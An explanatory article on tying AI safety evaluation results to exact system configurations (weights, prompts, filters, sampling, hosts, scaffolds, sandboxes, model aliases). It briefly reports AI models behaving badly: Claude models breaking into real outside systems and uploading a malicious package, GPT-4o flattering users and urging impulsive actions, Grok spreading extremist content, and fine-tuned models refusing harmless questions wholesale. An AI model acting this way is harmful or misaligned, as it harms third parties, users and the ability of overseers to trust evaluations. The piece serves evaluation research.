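# Tying AI safety evaluation results to the exact system configuration deployed

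## Why a safety result needs an exact system to refer to

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm, and the result is often a single rate. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests to a hosted model, a language model that runs on its provider's computers and that users reach over the internet. A second language model, the judge model, marks 12 of the 1,000 answers as harmful. The evaluator publishes a harmful-answer rate of 1.2% next to the name under which the provider sells the model.

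A hosted model's name does little to identify the system that the 1.2% describes, because the name refers to a service with many parts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the trained model, the instructions that precede the user's words, the filters that screen for misuse, the settings, the software and the hardware. In the paper, a system's configuration includes any component that may materially affect the behaviour under test. Providers can change most of these components without changing the name. Someone who reads the figure six months later and wants to know whether it holds for the current service has to find out which configuration the evaluator tested.

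### What the test is a test of

Even the standard definitions leave open whether an evaluation is of a model or a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of the performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts of "an AI model or system".

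A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Training adjusts the weights, and once training ends the provider can store and copy the file like any other. A system is what the provider builds around the file so that people can use it. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model. Their example of a system is ChatGPT, which combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

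According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), safety evaluations mainly test a model's capabilities, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network, and its propensities, such as whether it tends to flatter, deceive or show bias. The paper says these tests largely leave out the interface and the circumstances in which people use the product. Yet the decisions based on them are about the product. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an AI system may go into service, opens with the sentence "A deployment decision is a decision about a system, not about a model."

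Capability tests and safeguard tests are easily confused, as the 1,000 harmful requests show. *Safe for Whom?* counts tests that use such requests as capability evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats refusal testing as a test of safeguards, separate from capability testing. Evaluators measuring what a model can do would rather have safeguards off, because refusals hide its abilities, but those measuring what the public can get from the service have to leave them on. The guide therefore asks evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether 1.2% describes the model without safeguards or the product with them.

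The judge model, the list of requests and the written rules for what counts as harmful are all part of the measurement, not the system under test. A different judge might have marked 9 answers, or 20. The guide recommends that evaluators check a judge's verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

### The path of one request

Suppose one of the 1,000 requests asks for instructions on getting into a neighbour's wireless network. The evaluator's program sends this text to the provider along with the name of the model. A router, software that distributes incoming traffic, picks the machines that will handle it. Ristea and Mavroudis mention that besides the model's name, the choice can depend on the user's region and account tier, among other things.

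The service next assembles the text on which the model will work. It puts a system prompt in front of the user's words: instructions, from the provider or from the developer of an application, about such matters as tone, subjects and limits. An input filter may also check the request. This is typically a classifier, a separate and usually much smaller program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. If the filter blocks the request, the evaluator gets a stock message back and the model never runs. (Services differ in the order of these steps, and some have no such filter.)

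If the request passes, the model computes from its weights a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Sampling software draws one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating until the answer is complete. Sampling settings control the draw: a low temperature favors the most likely tokens, while top-p restricts the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen value p. Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. OpenAI's developer page *Models* lists five levels for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. Evaluators cannot always choose these settings. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, does not accept a custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Because the draw usually involves chance, the same request can produce a refusal one time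 and usable instructions the next.

If the service has an output filter, it runs last and can withhold a finished answer or cut it short. Whatever remains goes back to the evaluator and then to the judge model.

The judge therefore receives only what comes out at the end, and quite different services can produce the same count. Imagine a service whose input filter stops 600 of the 1,000 requests. The model refuses 370 of the remaining 400 and gives harmful answers to 30, and the output filter catches 18 of those. Twelve get through. Now imagine a service with no filters at all, whose model refuses 988 requests and answers 12. Both evaluators publish 1.2%. But if a business customer arranges to use the first model without its filters, it gets a model that gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the requests that reached it, and nobody knows what it would have done with the other 600. For the unfiltered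 service the published figure would still stand. (The numbers are invented.)

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity conditions of an evaluated system from its operational context. The identity conditions are its fixed attributes: its name, its version, details of its architecture where the evaluator can get them, and whether the developer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further). The operational context includes how the model is accessed, its settings, any tools it can call, the limits on its use and the hardware. The 1.2% figure was published with a name but no operational context.

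### Apps, developer interfaces and names

The route of access matters because the same provider usually offers at least two. An application programming interface (API) lets a developer's program send requests and receive answers. A consumer app, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, is a finished product with a chat window. An evaluator with 1,000 requests will normally prefer the API, because a short script can send them, but most of the public uses the app.

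Two systems can differ even when they use the same model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt. This prompt gives Claude current information about Anthropic's products and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API. A harmful-answer rate measured through the API therefore describes Claude without the instructions it gets in the apps.

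It can also be hard to tell which model an app is running. When OpenAI began to introduce GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on July 9, 2026, the model went to eligible paid plans but not to free or logged-out users, and availability could vary during the rollout. Two people using ChatGPT that day could therefore have been using different models.

API users have to name a model in each request, which sounds more exact. How exact it is depends on the kind of name. A snapshot is an identifier, traditionally with a date in it, that the provider presents as fixed. An alias is a more general name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time. The providers' own descriptions of some current names show the range:

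| Name in the request | Provider | What the name leads to |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Anthropic | One dated snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Anthropic | The most recent dated snapshot of that version |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | Anthropic | One fixed snapshot, although the name has no date |
| gpt-5.6 | OpenAI | The model gpt-5.6-sol |
| chat-latest | OpenAI | The latest model in ChatGPT for paying users, with regular updates |
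| gemini-3.5-flash | Google | A specific "stable" model |

The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or to an alias that can move to a newer version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that from the 4.6 generation onwards a dateless name is itself a snapshot, and calls it a common misconception that such names point to the latest version. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* says that snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model", but its list of "all available snapshots and aliases" has only one entry, the undated gpt-6-astra, and doesn't show which of the two it is. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

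If the evaluator recorded the 1.2% result under a model alias, that alias may now point to a model that nobody tested. Recording the snapshot is better because it should at least fix the weights, but Anthropic says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a given snapshot can still change.

### How ordinary software fixes the reference

Security researchers who work on conventional software rarely have this difficulty. When they find a flaw, they can register it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public catalogue that lists the product and versions each flaw affects. Auditors of firmware, the software built into a device, can be more precise by citing the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents. In practice, any change to the file, however small, produces a different hash. Anyone who later has a copy of the firmware can therefore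 compute its hash and compare it with the cited one to check whether the audit covered that exact file.

Software identifiers differ in how strictly they are tied to one version. In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions, each commit (a saved state of a project) is identified by a hash, which always refers to the same commit. A branch is a name designed to move forward with each new commit. A tag marks a particular commit, such as a release, and is supposed to stay there, though a maintainer can move or delete it. For hosted models, an alias works like a branch, and a snapshot works like a tag, since it stays fixed only if the provider keeps it fixed. Hosted models generally have no equivalent of the commit hash.

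A file of model weights has a hash like any other file, and a person who downloads an openly released model can check it. But the user of a hosted service never holds the file, and the file alone would not identify the system anyway. Similarly, the same source code gives a different program when put through a different compiler, which is why some software projects use "reproducible builds" that come out identical every time. The provider of a hosted model puts the system's pieces together afresh at each request, and the user sees only the output.

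Ristea and Mavroudis therefore distinguish two assertions in any claim that a system has some property. The first is that a certain configuration showed the property when it was tested. The second is that people who use the system under the same name, in the period or place the claim covers, are using that configuration. In the example, it may be true that 12 of 1,000 answers were harmful on the day of the test, but false that requests sent to the same name today reach the system that gave those answers. A hash or version number secures only the second assertion, and does not make the software safe or the test a good one.

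### Who uses the figure after the test day

During a test, the evaluator has no pressing need to specify the exact system, because it is the one responding. Problems arise when people use the result later, and they do not all need to know the same thing.

A researcher who repeats the test might send the same 1,000 requests to the same model name and count 40 harmful answers. The original count may have been wrong, the two tests may have differed in some detail, such as the system prompt or the judge, or the provider may have changed the system in between. If the first evaluator recorded only the model's name, the researcher has no good way to tell which explanation is right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings with the full logs, and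 warns that without them the logs may be impossible to interpret or reproduce later. These records can help researchers avoid many accidental differences between tests, but they cannot restore a configuration that the provider has since replaced.

Auditors often examine a model before its release, using access that the provider arranges. Afterwards, they need to know whether the system on sale is the one they examined, and when it stops being so. A regulator who has accepted an audit later needs to know whether the system in use is still the certified one, because the certificate doesn't cover a different system, which would have to be tested again. If the regulator cannot find out, Ristea and Mavroudis see two options, both burdensome: repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every use of the system as possibly a use of something uncertified.

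Firms that build on the model may never use the service that the evaluator tested. A bank that wants a customer-service chatbot might rent the model from a cloud company instead of its developer. The International Network cautions that different providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities", for example because one of them stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. So before the bank can rely on the 1.2% figure, it needs to know whether its supplier runs the same weights in the same way, and behind the same filters, as the tested service. The bank will also add its own system prompt, and probably tools for looking up accounts, neither of which was there when the evaluator sent the 1,000 requests.

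## The parts of a configuration and how much each changes safety results

How much the bank can still learn from the 1.2% figure depends on how strongly each part of the configuration affects the number of harmful answers. Researchers measure this by changing one part, keeping the others fixed and sending the same requests again. Most such comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because outsiders cannot isolate the parts of a commercial service.

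*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed systems into three layers. The first is the model, where changes include new weights and lower-precision versions of old ones. The second is the system around the model, which includes prompts, classifiers, document retrieval, tools, routing and limits on computation. The third is the surface, where changes include differences between the app and the API. The list below divides the first two layers more finely and adds the environment, which matters once a system can act as well as answer.

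| Component | What it includes | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers, with any fine-tuning | The developer, sometimes a customer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the user's words | The provider and the application's developer |
| Filter stack | Input and output classifiers, rules, blocking thresholds | The provider |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, length limits | The API user, within the provider's limits |
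| Serving stack | Inference software, numerical precision, batching, hardware, routing | The company that hosts the model |
| Tools and agent software | Search, code execution, the program that runs the model in a loop | The application's developer, or the evaluator |
| Environment | Files, accounts and networks within the system's reach | The evaluator in a test, the user in service |

### Weights and fine-tuning

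The weights determine the probabilities that every other component works with. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and it can remove safety training while leaving abilities almost intact. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) used three methods to alter safety-trained models from two families. Each method brought harmful compliance close to the top of a five-point scale on two sets of harmful requests. One method, a form of reinforcement learning, left a Qwen model's scores on ordinary capability tests close to the original's, so someone who compared only those scores would have taken the two for the same model.

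Sometimes the effect of fine-tuning appears only under a particular system prompt. In a small exploratory experiment in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on ordinary helpful answers. Some versions were trained with a system prompt that described good answers as earning reward, points or "florps", a nonsense unit. A control version was trained on the same kind of examples without this framing. The researchers then tested every version on 200 harmless questions under a system prompt that rewarded refusal. The control refused none of them. After training with any of the three framings, two of the models refused all 200, and the third refused between 79% and 100%, depending on the unit. An evaluator who tested these models under a neutral prompt might have seen no difference.

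Nor does a training recipe identify the weights. Models that developers train in the same way can still fail on different harmful requests, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.)

### System prompt

The system prompt is part of the text the model processes, so every word of it can shift the probabilities of the model's output. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested each of 13 models on the same items under prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. The models refused 20.8% of all items, harmful and harmless combined, when the prompt prioritized refusing, compared with 15.5% under the other prompts.

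A model that refuses more may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth borrow a pair of measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means it is more likely to refuse either kind.

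The average c was 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. The effect on d′ was smaller and varied from model to model, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from a general reluctance to answer. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, the formulas imply that a model would fail to refuse about 26% of unsafe requests under the answering prompts and 18% under the refusing ones, while its refusals of safe requests would rise from 4% to 7%.

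These rates are rough. A response that does not refuse may still be harmless, such as a clarifying question. The first judge was a small model, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of the 105 responses they checked.

The length of the system prompt also matters. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), researchers built up a system prompt paragraph by paragraph. The longer prompt raised Qwen-3 (30B)'s refusal rate on one class of off-topic requests from 2.5% to 23.5%. Across the models, accuracy on questions within the assigned subject hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change in refusals. A prompt written for safety can also have side effects. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), an instruction to consider possible harm made three models safer, but its effect on harmless requests varied.

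### Filter stack

Filters change the number of harmful answers that reach users without changing the model. In the earlier invented example of a service with two filters, 12 harmful answers got through out of 1,000 requests. The input filter let through 40% of requests, the model answered 7.5% of those harmfully, and the output filter missed 40% of the harmful answers. Multiplying these three rates gives the overall rate of 1.2%.

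0.4 × 0.075 × 0.4 = 0.012, or 1.2%

If the provider improves the output filter so that it misses only 20%, the rate halves to 0.6%. Without the output filter, the rate is 3.0%. Without either filter, it could be between 3.0% and 63.0%, depending on how the model responds to the 600 requests that the input filter had stopped.

A classifier typically gives each text a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. Moving that threshold changes the configuration and can change these numbers, even if the provider keeps the same filter.

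Outsiders can seldom measure how much a deployed system's filters change its safety results. Unless the provider arranges a test without safeguards, an outside evaluator sees only the combined rate for the model and its filters. Abraham and Bucknall studied nine model providers and seven hosting companies through public documents and standard API access, and they do not claim to have seen the companies' classifiers. The same open-weight model may also come with different filters at different hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes "safety wrappers" among the things that can vary.

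### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

For every token i that could come next, the model computes a score zᵢ, its logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, with the temperature T as a divisor:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The lower the temperature, the wider the gaps between the scores. Raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probabilities at temperature T.

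Suppose a model can continue in only two ways, and at temperature 1 it refuses with a probability of 99% and gives a harmful answer with a probability of 1%. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities are squared to 0.9801 and 0.0001, then rescaled, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01%, or about 1 in 9,800. At temperature 1.5, they are raised to the power of two thirds and rescaled, and the harmful answer has a probability of 4.5%, or about 1 in 22. With top-p at 0.95, the model never gives the harmful answer at any of the three temperatures, because the refusal alone has a probability above 95%. Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, so the effect of temperature on a token with a probability of 1% depends on how the remaining 99% is spread, and there would be no effect if 100 tokens had 1% each.

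A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the two-way example this gives:

| Temperature | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 36.7% | 99.0% |

The 1.2% rate could arise in two ways. Perhaps 12 of the 1,000 requests always get a harmful answer and the other 988 never do, in which case a hundred attempts at each request would still succeed on only 1.2% of them. Or perhaps every request has a 1.2% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt. By the same arithmetic, a hundred attempts at each request would then succeed at least once on about 70% of them. An evaluator who sends each request once cannot tell which is true.

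Real models fall somewhere between the two. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1, the five responses did not all get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, the share was 5% to 12%. Verdicts varied most for prompts that were not clearly harmful or harmless, especially requests for copyrighted text.

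Average full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although the two-way example would suggest that it rises with temperature. This is possibly because the models wrote less coherent answers at higher temperatures. Temperature had a clearer effect on how consistently the models refused than on how often they complied. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

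Reasoning effort is harder to specify, because a level such as "high" doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reasoning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b produce far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested level. A limit on output length can also cut the response off before the model has finished reasoning. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, the hosts with the tightest limits scored at most half as high as a reference installation on a test of scientific reasoning. An evaluator who records only the effort level has therefore not recorded how much reasoning took place.

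### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Larsen's verdicts changed for 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and the same request should give the same answer every time. Some of those changes came from the judge model, but the tested models' answers also varied.

The first reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds down to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next,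 so the total is 1.

Differences this small matter when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' cases, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another run, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

Hardware can change the order of addition from one run to the next. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models at temperature zero in twelve setups, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the software processes together). In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. The exam has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1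 point. In a 32-bit format, the standard deviation on the AIME exam was zero.

For a hosted service, the bigger cause is probably other people's traffic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the variation to server load. The server batches requests that arrive at about the same time, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found the argument convincing. In the company's own test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. According to a forum summary of the post, they produced one when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

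Changing the batch conditions rarely turns a refusal into a harmful answer, as far as Kadadekar (2026) could establish in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. In a first experiment on three small models, automatic scoring showed changed safety labels in 0.51% of cases when the batch conditions changed. A reviewer then read 63 candidates and judged only 17 to be genuine changes of behaviour. The rest were mostly scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one or two verdicts in a test of 1,000 requests.

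Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more answers changed from compliance to refusal than from refusal to compliance. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspicious cases, 22 changed label again with the standard software and none did with batch-independent arithmetic. The effect is real but too small to explain a jump from 12 harmful answers to 40.

### The same model at different hosts

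A company that hosts an open-weight model has to choose an inference engine, the program that loads the weights and generates text with them. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five popular engines with a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, temperature and hardware the same. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B differed by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently on all of them, so a small difference for one model doesn't guarantee a small difference for another.

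The DeepSeek model's accuracy on school mathematics ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Much of this gap came from default settings that a user could easily overlook. By default, the engine Ollama penalizes repeated words, and turning this off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an invisible marker to the start of the prompt, even when set to pass the text on unchanged. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. After Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults, rounding and the way engines reuse earlier computation still caused smaller differences, which had no consistent direction.

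Commercial hosts add their own configuration choices, and popular models have many hosts. In late 2025, Li and colleagues found that 23 of the 29 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Listed prices tended to be similar, but speed, maximum text length and error handling varied more.

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began comparing hosts with its own installation of the official weights, which it runs according to the developer's instructions. One test covers tool calling, in which the model has to request an action from another program in the right format. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on this test, while the reference installation scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference installation of that model. These scores measure capability, but they also matter for safety tests, because a model that cannot call its tools properly will fail at harmful tasks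 as well as useful ones. An evaluator who tested through a poor host could therefore mistake a formatting fault for safety.

### Tools and agent software

An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A surrounding program, which evaluators usually call a scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then decides what to do next. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it, and when the model has to stop.

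Changing the scaffold can greatly change what the same model achieves. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in interactive environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Each score is correct for the configuration tested. ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, but the scaffold can also matter when an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a computer network. A result from a standard scaffold may badly underestimate what an attacker could do with a better one.

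Agents also give different results when nothing changes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to proposed US guidance on evaluations, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The researchers ran each task five times and often got different outcomes. Agents often coped well with real faults, such as a tool that timed out, yet could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An evaluator comparing two scaffolds therefore needs to run each several times, or they may mistake chance variation for an effect of the software.

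The harm an agent can do also depends on its tools. In the Princeton researchers' tests on a simulated customer-service desk, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. In a plain chat window, the same model could have stated a wrong amount but could not have charged anyone. Testing the bank's chatbot without its tools would miss this kind of failure.

### Test environment and network access

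Evaluators normally confine the effects of an agent's actions to a sandbox, a computer system isolated from the outside. The sandbox's contents affect the result. For example, an agent cannot steal a password if the sandbox contains none, and it may behave differently if it thinks it is in a simulation.

In 2026 a misconfiguration connected some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the internet, although the company had told the Claude models being tested that they were in a simulation. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models broke into real outside systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

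These incidents do not show how much network access changed the models' choices, because nobody ran the same tests with the connection closed as a control, at least not as part of the incidents. Access clearly changed the consequences, since in a closed sandbox the upload would have been just another step in an exercise. The incidents also show that a description of a test can be wrong. Anyone who had recorded the environment from the plan would have written "simulated, no internet access". The configuration is whatever actually ran, so evaluators need to check the environment as well as describe it.

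### Hard cases

Some things that affect an answer are difficult to place, because they change constantly or differ between users.

A retrieval index is a collection of documents that the system searches for passages to give the model. If it contains instructions for making a weapon, a model that could not have written them may still be able to summarise them. The index is therefore part of the configuration of any service that uses one, even if its owner updates it every night. An evaluator can record the version of a private index. If the system searches the open web, which has no version, the evaluator can in practice keep copies of the pages it retrieved instead.

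Many services write today's date into the system prompt. That date will rarely affect the response to a request for help with a burglary, but it could change the answer to a question about who may vote next week. The date of the test is not part of the system, but Li and colleagues include it in their definition of a hosted service because the service varies over time. The test date stands in for all the changes that the evaluator could not observe.

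A user's account tier determines which model, limits or filters the user gets, but the tier itself is normally not passed to the model. If free and paying users get exactly the same configuration, the tier does not affect the result. Outsiders usually cannot check whether the configurations are the same, so it is safer to record the tier.

Stored memory is the hardest part of the configuration to handle. Some chat products save facts about a user and insert them into later conversations, so the model can receive different text when two people type the same question. There is evidence that such details matter. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examines how personas, descriptions of a person added to the prompt, contribute to refusals of harmless requests, though in models that are now old. An evaluator who uses a fresh account treats empty memory as a fixed part of the configuration, and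 the result applies to new users. A claim about all users requires varying the memory across a sample, just as a claim about harmful requests in general requires a sample of requests.

A component is part of the configuration if changing it could change the reported figure while the requests, the judge and the scoring rules stay the same. Whether a component belongs therefore depends partly on which figure is reported. The speed of a service hardly matters to a refusal rate, but it matters a great deal to an agent that has ten minutes to finish a task. Components with small effects also belong. Batching may alter one or two verdicts in a thousand and fine-tuning may alter all of them, but both can change the count.

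## How a model's name can stay fixed while the system behind it changes

A published safety result seldom lists all of these components. It usually gives a name, and readers trust that the name identifies the configuration the evaluator tested. Ristea and Mavroudis describe what must be true for that trust to be justified.

### From a name to a configuration

Their framework has identifiers, such as model names, on one side and configurations on the other. A resolution maps the identifiers to the configurations:

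r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

I is the set of identifiers and S is the set of configurations that matter for a given kind of safety claim. The symbol ⊥ means that an identifier resolves to no configuration, as happens after a provider retires a model. In ordinary software, a public registry often resolves identifiers by returning one file for each name and version number. For a hosted model, the provider's routing resolves them, and users cannot inspect it.

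Routing can depend on the time, the region and the account, so the same identifier i may lead to different configurations in different circumstances c. Ristea and Mavroudis write r(i; c) for the configuration that i leads to in c. The context C of a claim is the full range of circumstances in which somebody means to use it. The identifier is referentially stable over C if there is a single configuration s such that

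r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A model alias may point to the same system for one account throughout an afternoon but change over a year. Some identifiers are stable only because an institution maintains them. For example, a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code attached to a journal article, keeps leading to the same article because publishers and a central registry have committed to maintaining the link.

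A claim is bound if its identifier is stable over the claim's context and leads to something, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may still be true of the system the evaluator tested, but later parties can't reliably use the identifier to find that system.

Suppose an evaluator tests an open-weight model and publishes the file's hash along with the software and settings. The evaluator reports 12 harmful answers in 1,000, but the correct number is 42 because the judge model misclassified another 30 as refusals. The claim is false, but it is bound to a specific system, so anyone can rebuild that system, repeat the count and find the mistake. Now suppose another evaluator tests a model through an alias in March and correctly counts 12 harmful answers. In April, the provider points the alias to a new snapshot without disclosing which one it pointed to before. This claim is true of the March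 system but unbound, because readers can't tell which snapshot was tested.

How long a model's name must refer to the same configuration, and for how many users, depends on how the evaluation result will be used. A researcher repeating a study needs the name to lead to the same configuration as in the original, even on a later date and from a different account. An audit needs the name to refer to one configuration for every user from the release until the provider declares a change. If the provider makes an undeclared change, the audit certificate is no longer tied to the deployed configuration, and nobody outside the provider knows.

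Ristea and Mavroudis illustrate this with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings. According to the paper, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

A claim about a model on one host may not hold on another, even on the same day, because each host sets which system the model's name points to. This is also true of closed models, such as the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud.

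### Changes under the same name

The best-known early study of the problem is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so the score fell sharply even though neither version could really do the task. The test therefore showed a change in the model's behaviour but could not show whether its capability had changed.

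That criticism matters less for safety tests, because a refusal rate is a measure of behaviour. A more serious limitation here is that the two versions were openly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes. The study showed how far behaviour can move from one version to the next, but not that a supposedly fixed version had drifted.

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights while the name in ChatGPT stayed the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI accepts can raise safety concerns, including about mental health. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the earlier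 version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a user who selected GPT-4o could have reached the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a corrective prompt.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Its pre-launch test results generally looked good, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. A published figure for how often GPT-4o refused to help with burglary might have stayed accurate after the update, but a figure for how it treated people in distress probably would not have.

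Grok's changes in 2025 were mostly to its system prompt. In February, the prompt included an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made what xAI called "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI restored the prompt and promised to publish its future system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

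PolitiFact reports that in early July xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler. The company blamed a software update upstream of the bot, which it said was active for 16 hours and independent of the language model. On July 9 xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, and it changed the prompt again on July 11 and July 15.

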